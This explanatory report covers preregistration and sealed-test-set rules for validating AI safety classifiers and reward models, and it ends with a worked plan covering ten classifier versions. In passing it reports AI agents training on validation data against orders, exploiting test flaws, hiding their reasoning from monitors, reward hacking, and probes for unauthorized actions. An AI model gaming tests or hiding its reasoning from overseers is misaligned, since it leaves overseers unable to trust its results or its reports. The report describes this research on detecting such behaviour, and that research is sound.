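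*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tests a probe that predicts whether an AI agent is about to do something unauthorized. The probe separated violations from other actions well (AUROC 0.941), but it failed its registered comparisons with monitors that read text. One of these, which read the agent's written reasoning, scored 0.022 higher. The probe won a registered comparison on false reports when the agents were instructed to hide their reasoning. The abstract reports that win and refers readers to a public record for the failed tests, so registration still left the researchers free to choose which registered results to emphasize.

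Two other probe studies had registered criteria that failed:

- *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) required an AUROC of at least 0.70 from a probe for capitulation, meaning that a model gives in to pressure. The probe failed in five of eight models. In one model where it passed, the plan required a further experiment, but the researchers postponed it under a spending limit in the same plan.
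- *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could read information about an option that a model had not chosen. The probe did little better than chance. The researchers recorded the hypothesis as not met and ruled out using the same test set to select new methods.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) is a study of guard models, which are language models that judge whether content or actions are safe. The researchers fixed 64 test cases and their edited versions before running any guard model on the edits. However, they had already seen the labels and earlier guard results for the original cases, and they explain that they do not use "frozen" to mean preregistered.

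### No preregistered validation of a reward model

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fully preregistered the validation of a reward model, which would include setting a pass mark for the quality of a model trained against it. Three studies address related questions.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a preregistered study of whether language models that invent citations are exploiting flaws in the reward used to train them. The researchers list their amendments with dates and reasons. In one, they disclose that they had tested only 12 of the 23 planned model versions and had already found no significant effect. They then collected data from three more versions under a rule written beforehand.

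*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) used an automatic judge to supply the reward. The researchers froze their main predictions on September 1, before the formal results. The judge marked 56.2% of the placebo group's answers correct, while separate raters who could not see the group labels accepted 5.0%. The team based its main conclusions on the separate raters, which were also AI models, not humans. The gap shows how misleading a success criterion can be when the judge that supplies the reward also measures success.

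*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used a reward based on a set of programming tests rather than a learned model, and some faulty programs could pass those tests. The researchers planned an audit of those programs and wrote three possible conclusions in advance. The audit's result would determine which one they could use. The audit failed its quality check, and so did a replacement, in which evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. The researchers' main measure of faulty rewards came from a second, stricter set of tests, so it did not depend on the audit.

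### How a hash lock works

Many of these researchers used SHA-256, a procedure that turns any file into a 256-bit number called a hash. The tester in the running example would use it as follows:

1. Save the complete plan as a file. To keep the plan private for now, add a long random string, so that nobody can guess its contents by hashing likely plans.
2. Compute the file's hash, usually written as 64 characters.
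3. Publish the hash or give it to someone else.
4. Run the test.
5. Release the file, so that anyone can compute its hash and compare the two.

Changing the required recall in the document from 95% to 94% would change about half of the hash's 256 bits. A tester would need around 2^256 attempts to find a different file with the same hash, or 2^128 if they prepared both files together, and no computer can do either. A matching hash therefore proves that the document is unchanged. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) reports that its protocol file is byte for byte the version last registered.

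The hash does not prove that the plan came before the results, because a tester can write and hash a plan afterwards. It also does not show how many plans the tester prepared. The seven choices in the running example allow 128 analyses, so a tester could hash a plan for each one before the test and later reveal only one that passed. The hash does not rule out an earlier run either. The tester could see a recall of 94% on Monday, hash a plan on Tuesday that leaves out cyber abuse, and carry out the registered analysis on Wednesday.

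Software repositories offer only slightly better evidence of timing. Each saved version, or commit, has a hash that depends on the version before it, so changing an old commit changes every later hash. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a study of detecting computing errors, claims that its commit history proves the order of events "independently of our word for it". But a repository's owner can rebuild the whole history and set the dates. In September 2026, Leong rewrote a repository's history to remove details about the computers used. The registration documents did not change, and Leong published a list linking the old commit hashes to the new ones. Nothing suggests bad faith, but the case shows that a commit history is good evidence of timing only if someone else kept a copy from before the run.

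### Independent time stamps and public logs

An independent time stamp prevents backdating. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the tester sends a hash of the plan to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs both. The authority never sees the plan, but anyone can check the signature with the authority's public key to confirm that the plan existed by that time.

PRML, an open format from the company whose founder counted published pass marks in Singapore, combines these steps. According to the funding request on Manifund, the tester fills in nine fields, and the software writes them in a standard layout because even an extra space would change the hash. It then hashes the file and gets an RFC 3161 time stamp. After the test, anyone can check the record offline, and the software returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. Versions in four programming languages produce identical files,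 but the format has almost no users and has not yet had the independent security review that its author is trying to fund.

The tester can also enter the hash in Rekor, a public log that only allows additions. Hashes link the entries, so people who keep copies of the log's signed summaries can detect if its operator later removes or alters an entry. A log could expose a tester who filed 128 plans if readers accept only logged plans and can tell which entries belong to the same tester. Otherwise the tester could file the other plans elsewhere or under different names.

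PRML's author claims that the format "proves the bar was locked first". This is a slight overstatement, because a time stamp dates the plan but not the first run. In the same request, the author acknowledges that PRML cannot yet link a plan to evidence from the run that tested it. Even with that link, researchers could have done an earlier run without recording it, unless somebody else controlled the test data.

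AI experiments are so fast that a freeze date alone is weak evidence that the analysis was fixed before any results were seen. Nandakishore's check of the published accuracy took about six minutes, and the final pass over the second half of the test cases took eight. The freeze time of 15:50 is self-reported, and the next recorded run began at 15:51. Unlike a heart trial, which lasts years, an undisclosed earlier run would fit easily into an afternoon.

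Established registries already provide independent time stamps. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered an evaluation with OSF, the Center for Open Science's registry, at 00:36 UTC on October 1. The model had to meet four criteria at once. Li later evaluated a second model on the same test set and disclosed that the set had already been used once, which readers could not have learned from the time stamp.

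*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze the plan for one of its studies in its own repository on October 26 and published the plan's hash. The repository is not public, so readers cannot yet check the hash against the file.

### How far to trust these cases

The disclosures are often very good. Leong gives planned and actual sample sizes side by side, and Nandakishore even lists an accidental rerun a minute after the freeze. In *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of how language models lose learned rules, Li and Sreedhar (2026) count a prediction that missed by 0.008 as a failure. Outsiders who checked the psychology studies described earlier against their plans found that full disclosure was rare. For the AI studies, we mostly have the researchers' own disclosures, which may be incomplete.

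Outside verification is much rarer. Guan's team and Nandakishore both acknowledge that no third party confirmed when they froze their plans. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, likewise uses "pre-registered" for files with locally recorded times and hashes. When an AI paper uses that word, it is worth checking where the researchers kept the plan and who dated it.

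The failed criteria are the best evidence that freezing a plan changed what researchers reported. Guan's team and Nandakishore each published a failure that a plausible alternative analysis would have turned into a pass or near-pass. We cannot estimate from these cases how often preregistration has this effect, because the researchers chose to preregister and may have been unusually candid anyway. Teams that froze a plan and then abandoned the paper would also be missing from the literature.

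The researchers also had less at stake than a company testing its own classifier. Nandakishore had no financial interest in the model, and Guan's team could publish a failed forecast alongside a more interesting discovery. A developer whose product launch depends on the result has a stronger reason to drop an unfavorable setting or try another threshold, and none of these studies tested whether a frozen plan would prevent that.

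## Registration rules for systems that change every few days

A company that retrains its classifier every four days produces about 90 versions a year. The plans described so far each cover one test, so the company would need about 90 of them, and critics of preregistration reasonably doubt that anyone would write or read them all.

Reviewers of a registered report typically take several months, and in three months the company would replace its classifier 22 times. Attackers change their methods too, so a plan written in January cannot list a jailbreak invented in March. AI agents also do much of the experimenting now. The agents that Bertran and colleagues studied went through up to several hundred rounds of editing, training and testing, far more than a reviewer could approve one at a time. Carro, Burnell and colleagues write that *PREP-Eval*, their protocol for preregistering AI evaluations,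 does not suit very short timelines or well-established routine evaluations.

Frequent changes make it hard to preregister experiments, but they are much less of an obstacle to preregistering deployment decisions. Developers and their agents can explore on development data without registering anything. They need to set in advance the rule for deciding whether to deploy a version, and that rule can stay the same while the classifier changes. Fast experiments make such a rule more necessary, because an agent that can run the final test a hundred times in an afternoon has a hundred chances to pass by luck.

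### A rule approved once

Medical regulators already use standing rules to approve changes in advance. A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States may need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for each significant change, which would make frequent retraining impractical. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

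The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI divides the plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from another brand of scanner. Each must be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use.
- The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will carry out and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing the update and informing users.
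- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the combined effect of several changes.

If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not release the change.

A classifier developer could register a plan that lists the modifications it covers, such as retraining on new examples, replacing the underlying model with a smaller one, and resetting the threshold by a registered rule. Using the classifier for a new category of harm would fall outside the plan, because the test set contains no prompts in that category.

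The FDA has used such plans since at least 2020, when it authorized software that guides users through heart ultrasound scans. But this shows only that regulators and manufacturers can agree on a plan. A manufacturer keeps the records of later changes in its own quality system, so outsiders cannot easily find out how many updates failed or whether the manufacturer altered a test to make a failing update pass. No study seems to have compared the safety of devices with such plans and similar devices without them. The FDA can also penalize a manufacturer that departs from its plan, and no regulator has quite that role for a chatbot's safety classifier.

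### One error budget for many versions

A registration rule that covers every new version has to account for repeated testing. If each version has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions wrongly passes is about 40%.

Continuous integration is the practice of running automatic tests on every change to a program before accepting it. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this for machine-learning models. The developer specifies the condition for acceptance, the tolerated margin of error, the total permitted chance of a wrong decision and the number of versions to test. The software then calculates how many labeled examples the test set needs.

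The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For a single version, chosen without knowledge of the test set, the chance that the measured score exceeds the true one by ε or more is at most

e^(−2nε²)

where n is the number of test items. If k different versions could reach the test, and δ is the total permitted chance of error, each version gets a share of δ/k. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ/k gives

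n = ln(k/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose a developer plans to test 32 versions, with a margin of two percentage points (ε = 0.02) and a total error of 5%. The required test set size depends on what the developer learns after each test.

In one arrangement, the developer hears only "fail" until a version passes, and then the test set is retired. The second version is the one the developer would build after one failure, the third is the one the developer would build after two, and so on. There is only one possible sequence of failures, so k is 32:

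n = ln(32/0.05) / 0.0008 ≈ 8,100

In the other arrangement, the developer hears "pass" or "fail" every time and continues with the same test set. The second version may now depend on which answer the first received, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions and 2^31 possible 32nd versions. These add up to 2^32 − 1, or about 4.3 billion:

n = ln(2^32/0.05) / 0.0008 ≈ 31,500

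The number of possible versions is 134 million times as large, but the test set is only about four times as large, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. Reusing a test set also takes far fewer items than replacing it for each version. Collecting 8,100 new items for each of the 32 versions would take about 258,000 in total.

These guarantees hold only if the custodian of the test set reveals nothing else. If the developer also learns the score, or sees which prompts the classifier missed, there are many more possible histories and the calculation fails.

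Renggli and colleagues further reduce the number of labels needed when the condition compares a new version with the old one. If both versions give the same answer to an item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item's label does not affect the difference between their scores. The developer can therefore label only the items on which the versions disagree. Such methods cut the number of labels by up to a factor of 100 for some common conditions. However, a comparison with the previous version does not show that either version meets a fixed safety requirement.

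Comparing each version only with the last can also allow a slow decline. If each version may be up to half a point worse than the one before, ten versions can lose five points without any of them failing. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. In their simulations, accuracy regularly deteriorated under policies that did not control the error rate, while policies that controlled it limited the decline and still approved most useful changes. For a safety classifier, the simplest protection is to compare every version with the same requirement.

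A later paper, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), builds more directly on the same idea. Dividing the allowed error equally among all possible versions is often too strict, because successive versions give similar answers and many are improvements. When a version passes, the paper's method transfers its unused share of the error to later tests. This method approved substantially more good modifications than equal division while controlling the rate of bad ones.

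### Uneven shares and early stopping

Clinical researchers face a similar problem with interim results. If they check a trial five times as the data come in and stop whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level, an ineffective treatment will appear to work about 14% of the time. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed a solution now called *alpha spending* (alpha is the permitted chance of a false positive). Before the trial, researchers choose a curve that sets how much of the 5% they may have used by each stage. One common curve allows a false-positive chance of only about 0.6% by the halfway point, so declaring success early requires very strong evidence, and most of the 5% remains for the final analysis.

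A developer can divide an error budget among versions in the same way. If the first version gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on, the budget never runs out. But the tenth version gets only 0.005%, so it needs a near-perfect score or a very large test set. If the shares shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/k² for the kth version, the tenth gets 0.03%.

The stopping boundaries used in clinical trials do not transfer directly to classifiers that keep changing. Each interim analysis in a trial examines the same treatment with more data, so the results are strongly correlated, and the formulas for the boundaries rely on that correlation. A new version of a classifier may behave quite differently from the last one. Without evidence of how similar the versions are, the developer should assume that the chances of error add up across them.

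Another method lets the tester stop collecting prompts at any time. The tester starts with a score of 1. Each time the classifier catches a harmful prompt, the tester multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Each time it misses one, the tester multiplies by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. For a classifier with a true recall of exactly 95%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.02/0.05) = 1

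and for a worse classifier it is below 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, puts the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 at no more than one in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt, stop as soon as the score reaches 20, and claim a recall above 95% with 95% confidence.

This freedom requires some extra prompts. A classifier that misses nothing needs 97 prompts to pass instead of 59, and one with a single miss needs 127 instead of 93. But the tester no longer has to decide the sample size beforehand, and adding 34 prompts after an early miss is no longer a problem. For ten versions, each tested on new prompts, each version's score would have to reach 200 to limit it to a 0.5% share of the error. A classifier with a true recall of 98% would need about 440 prompts on average to reach that score.

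The tester still has to register the multipliers, the source of the prompts and the labeling rules before the first prompt, since choosing any of them later would invalidate the guarantee.

### Putting the data and the plan in other hands

These calculations all assume that developers and their agents cannot see the test set. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents that had access to validation examples and orders to maximize the score often trained on those examples, so an instruction not to look at the test set is poor protection.

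In the summer of 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a program of blind tests called AITE. According to NIST (2026), some participants contribute private datasets and a task for each, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on data that their developers cannot see, then publishes each model's name, metric, score and uncertainty. Because NIST publishes results for all submitted systems, a developer cannot enter several models and reveal only the best one, as companies could on Chatbot Arena.

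NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, each with its own test plan:

| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, which are tiny electronic devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

None of them tests a safety classifier or a reward model. The public safety task is the closest, because its detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms into one weighted score. The program is also new and launched with results from one example model. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks.

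NIST's program would have to change before it could be used to approve frequent updates. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a developer with a new version every four days might replace each version before getting its result. Publishing every score would also give a developer more information than the "pass" or "fail" on which an error budget is based. But the division of roles is useful, because several companies could contribute harmful prompts to a shared test set that an independent body would hold and run.

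A developer who needs to keep the plan itself private can use an embargo, filing the plan with a registry that dates it but doesn't publish it until an agreed time. Carro and colleagues allow for this, and suggest sharing a private plan with a trusted third party or a review board. A hash lock gives similar evidence of the plan's contents, but with an embargo the registry will publish the plan even if the developer no longer wants it published.

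Outside researchers embedded in an AI company, with some of the access that employees have, could hold both the data and the plan. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organizations that study or test AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal alignment evaluations detect behavior such as deception.

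People disagree about whether these arrangements are independent enough. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The terms also allow Apollo to explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

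More than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have protection from retaliation for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unwelcome conclusions. These conditions make evaluators harder to influence, but they do not require a plan fixed in advance, so an independent evaluator could still choose a metric after seeing the results. Independence removes the financial motive for doing so, though evaluators may have other reasons to want a particular result.

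Classifiers may also change much more often than evaluators report on them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly. A company that updates its classifier every four days would release about 22 versions between quarterly reports. Evaluators could not examine each one in depth, but they could keep the test set, run the registered test on every version, and report all the results each quarter.

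*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include giving developers time to fix problems before the findings are published. The delay makes sense when a report would reveal a working attack. For a validation, evaluators should publish the original failure along with the retest result, or readers may believe that the classifier passed the first time.

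### What current proposals would fix in advance

PREP-Eval comes closest to full preregistration among recent proposals for AI evaluation. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to state the purpose of the evaluation, define success in terms of metrics and uncertainty, justify their methods, and specify the analysis. Evaluators register this plan with a time stamp before they collect the data, and explain any deviations in the final report. The protocol also allows repeated cycles. A team can register a light version of the plan, get comments, and revise it before the full evaluation. It can also specify which tests are for monitoring development and which are for the final model.

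This would settle most of the choices in the running example but leave three gaps. Under PREP-Eval, evaluators explore the data after the full collection and adjust the analysis plan if they find unexpected patterns. They must disclose the change, but a tester who has seen 24 misses could still adjust the plan in the classifier's favor. The protocol also doesn't specify how to turn results into a deployment decision, because the acceptable error depends on the use. Finally, it sets no limit on the total chance of error over repeated cycles.

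Carro and colleagues have not yet shown that PREP-Eval changes results. They illustrate it with five reconstructions of existing studies and one hypothetical case.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on test settings. To compare models, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either a shared harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) or a standard set chosen up front. To test safeguards, it recommends using the strongest credible attack within a defined budget. Most of its other recommendations concern what to report afterwards. It does not recommend registering a plan or setting a pass mark.

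In an example from the playbook, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. The correction was sound, but the reviewers had to decide after the run which successes were genuine. A developer reviewing its own classifier could make similar decisions in its own favor, so a plan should define what disqualifies a result and require reviewers to apply that definition to successes and failures alike.

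The playbook also gives a good example of changing a standing test. When METR expanded its task set and moved to new software, it reported the change and retested models under the new conditions. A classifier developer who replaces a test set should likewise run the deployed classifier on the new set, so that nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the classifier.

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three sections, on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. Defining objectives first removes some flexibility, but the practices are voluntary, and the announcement mentions neither registration nor a rule for passing. NIST sought comments on the draft until March 31, 2026.

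Two other proposals start from the developer's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors use non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that verify or falsify safety claims, with public reports. Both require a developer to commit to a claim, so it cannot later say it promised something weaker.

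A claim can be written down in advance without specifying what result would refute it. One of the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control. If evaluators found one ambiguous attempt in a million conversations, they could not tell from the wording alone whether the claim had failed. A classifier claim such as "our safeguards are robust" has the same problem, which can be avoided by setting a measurable threshold, such as "recall is at least 95% on this sealed test set."

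Exact criteria do not suit a search for unknown failures, because evaluators cannot list those failures in advance. In the same pilot, METR will look for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's existing tests may have missed, setting its own priorities as it goes. This kind of work should remain exploratory, but a developer can use it to find new kinds of harmful prompts and include them in the next registered test.

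### A plan for ten versions

The running example can now become a standing rule. The developer expects to test ten versions, one every four days. An outside custodian holds the sealed test set, and the developer registers this plan before the first test:

| Item | Registered rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | English text prompts to one chatbot, in three categories: cyber abuse, weapons and self-harm |
| Permitted changes | New training data, retraining, a different underlying model |
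| Threshold | The lowest that flags at most 0.4% of harmless validation prompts |
| Sealed test set | 3,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless prompts, with labels settled before the first test |
| Pass mark | At most 105 misses and at most 100 false alarms |
| Feedback | The custodian answers only "pass" or "fail" |
| Recent sample | For each test, 200 new harmful prompts from the previous two weeks, with at most 15 misses |
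| Deployment | Only if the version meets both the pass mark and the limit for the recent sample |
| End | After ten tests or 60 days, the custodian publishes every result and starts a new set |

The limit of 105 missed prompts comes from dividing the 5% error budget equally among all the versions the developer could submit. Because each version can depend on the earlier "pass" or "fail" results, ten tests allow for up to 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, different versions, and each gets a share of 0.0049%. A classifier with a true recall of exactly 95% has a 0.0045% chance of missing 105 or fewer of 3,000 prompts, which is within that share, and a 0.0066% chance of missing 106 or fewer, which exceeds it. The exact binomial calculation needs far fewer prompts here than Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same bound for any recall and is therefore loose when recall is close to 100%.

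The chance that any version with a recall below 95% passes is then at most 5% over all ten tests. A classifier with a true recall of 97% passes this part of each test about 95% of the time. To match both of these rates with new prompts for every version, the developer would need about 1,800 harmful prompts per version, or 18,000 in total.

The limit on false alarms has no such margin, because wrongly blocking slightly more than 0.5% of harmless prompts annoys users but does not let harmful requests through. Adding this limit cannot weaken the recall guarantee, since it can only turn a pass into a fail.

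The recent sample protects against distribution shift. Red-teamers should write its prompts using current attack methods, because a sample of flagged traffic would contain none of the classifier's misses. The developer may see the full results, since nobody will reuse the prompts in another registered test. A classifier with 95% recall on recent attacks would miss more than 15 prompts about 4% of the time, and one with 90% recall would do so about 86% of the time.

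**Emergency changes.** If somebody finds a new jailbreak, the developer can add an emergency blocking rule immediately. The rule can only add to what the existing classifier flags, so recall cannot fall on any set of prompts and the developer can skip the recall test. The developer still checks the rule for false alarms on its own harmless prompts. The rule expires after 14 days unless a version that includes it passes the normal test. If a faulty update blocks many harmless users, the developer can return to the last version that passed, while keeping any emergency rules in force.

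**Amendments.** The developer may correct a fault in the test software if the custodian reruns every affected prompt, including those the classifier caught. Someone outside the product team who does not know the scores must approve the correction. Changing the labels, harm categories or pass mark ends the plan, and the custodian prepares a new test set. No amendment can change the result of a completed test.

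If a version fails the test, the developer does not deploy it and keeps the previous version in service. The developer can use its own data and the recent sample to look for the cause, but gets no examples from the sealed set. Every submission counts as one of the ten tests, even if the developer later calls it a mistake. After three failures in a row, an outside reviewer checks the test itself for faults before the developer submits again.

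If a version misses more than 15 prompts in the recent sample, the custodian runs the version in service on the same 200 prompts. If that version also misses more than 15, the developer switches within 24 hours to a stricter, preregistered backup threshold that flags 2% of harmless validation prompts. The custodian then replaces the sealed set, because it no longer resembles current attacks.

An invented sequence of ten tests shows how the rules work. The developer would not see the numbers from the sealed set (misses in 3,000 and false alarms in 20,000) until the end:

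| Test | Change | Misses in 3,000 | False alarms in 20,000 | Misses in recent 200 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First version | 131 | 74 | 8 | Fail, and the launch waits |
| 2 | More cyber-abuse examples in training | 97 | 82 | 6 | Pass |
| 3 | Smaller model to reduce costs | 118 | 79 | 9 | Fail, and version 2 stays |
| 4 | Smaller model retrained | 101 | 88 | 7 | Pass |
| 5 | Emergency rule made permanent | 100 | 113 | 5 | Fail, and the rule stays temporary |
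| 6 | Jailbreak examples added to training instead | 95 | 84 | 6 | Pass, and the rule ends |
| 7 to 9 | Routine retraining | 92 to 99 | 80 to 86 | 7 to 10 | Pass each time |
| 10 | Routine retraining | 94 | 83 | 19 | Not deployed, and version 9 is checked |

Version 1 failed even though its measured recall was 95.6%. Its true recall may well have been above 95%, but the evidence was too weak to support a claim that has to hold over ten tests. Version 10 did well on the sealed set but badly on recent attacks, a weakness the developer would have missed by using only the sealed set.

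### Cost, secrecy and other objections

The plan requires a lot of labeling. It needs 5,000 labeled harmful prompts in 40 days, counting the recent samples, or about 45,000 over a full year at that pace. Using ten separate sets of 400 would reduce the 40-day total to 4,000. But if each version gets a 0.5% share of the error, a classifier could miss at most nine prompts in its set, and one with 97% recall would pass about a quarter of the time.

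Carro and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that evaluators must specify the analysis eventually, and that doing so early can keep them from collecting unusable data. This argument addresses the cost of the paperwork but not the cost of the labels. A smaller company could save more by deploying an update every two weeks, or 26 versions a year. Because each sealed set expires after 60 days, it would need about six sets and 23,000 harmful prompts in total, roughly half as many. Emergency rules would still let it respond quickly to new attacks.

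Secrecy is a weaker objection, because the developer can publish the pass mark, the number of tests and the rules for failure without revealing any prompt or successful attack. It can put the details of the categories and the threshold under embargo. Attackers gain little from learning that a classifier must catch 95% of harmful prompts, since this doesn't tell them which ones it misses. The custodian has to be trustworthy, because a leak would help attackers and ruin the test set.

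Test data also becomes outdated, and the developer won't notice this if the set is sealed. The recent sample reduces this problem, but 200 prompts cannot represent every new attack, and red-teamers may not think of the methods that real attackers use. Replacing the sealed set more often helps, but each new set needs more labels and its own error budget. With nine sets a year and a 5% error for each, the chance of at least one wrong pass could be as high as 37% if the developer kept submitting versions with a recall just below 95%. To keep the total for the year at 5%, the custodian would have to lower the limit from 105 misses to 99. A classifier with a recall of 97% would then pass about 85% of the time instead of 95%.

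The last objection is that developers aim for whatever number they publish. Aiming at this one is mostly harmless, because they cannot see the test prompts. To pass more often than not, they need a classifier with a true recall of about 96.5%, and the surest way to reach that is to improve the classifier. But they may stop improving it at that point, or neglect weapons prompts if cyber-abuse prompts are easier to catch. The plan can set a minimum recall for each category without using more of the error budget, as long as the custodian still gives a single answer.

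A more serious risk is that the developer could still set an easy pass mark, either at the outset or in the next plan. Someone else therefore has to review the mark whenever a new plan begins. A standing rule cuts the number of plans that reviewer has to read from 90 a year to nine.
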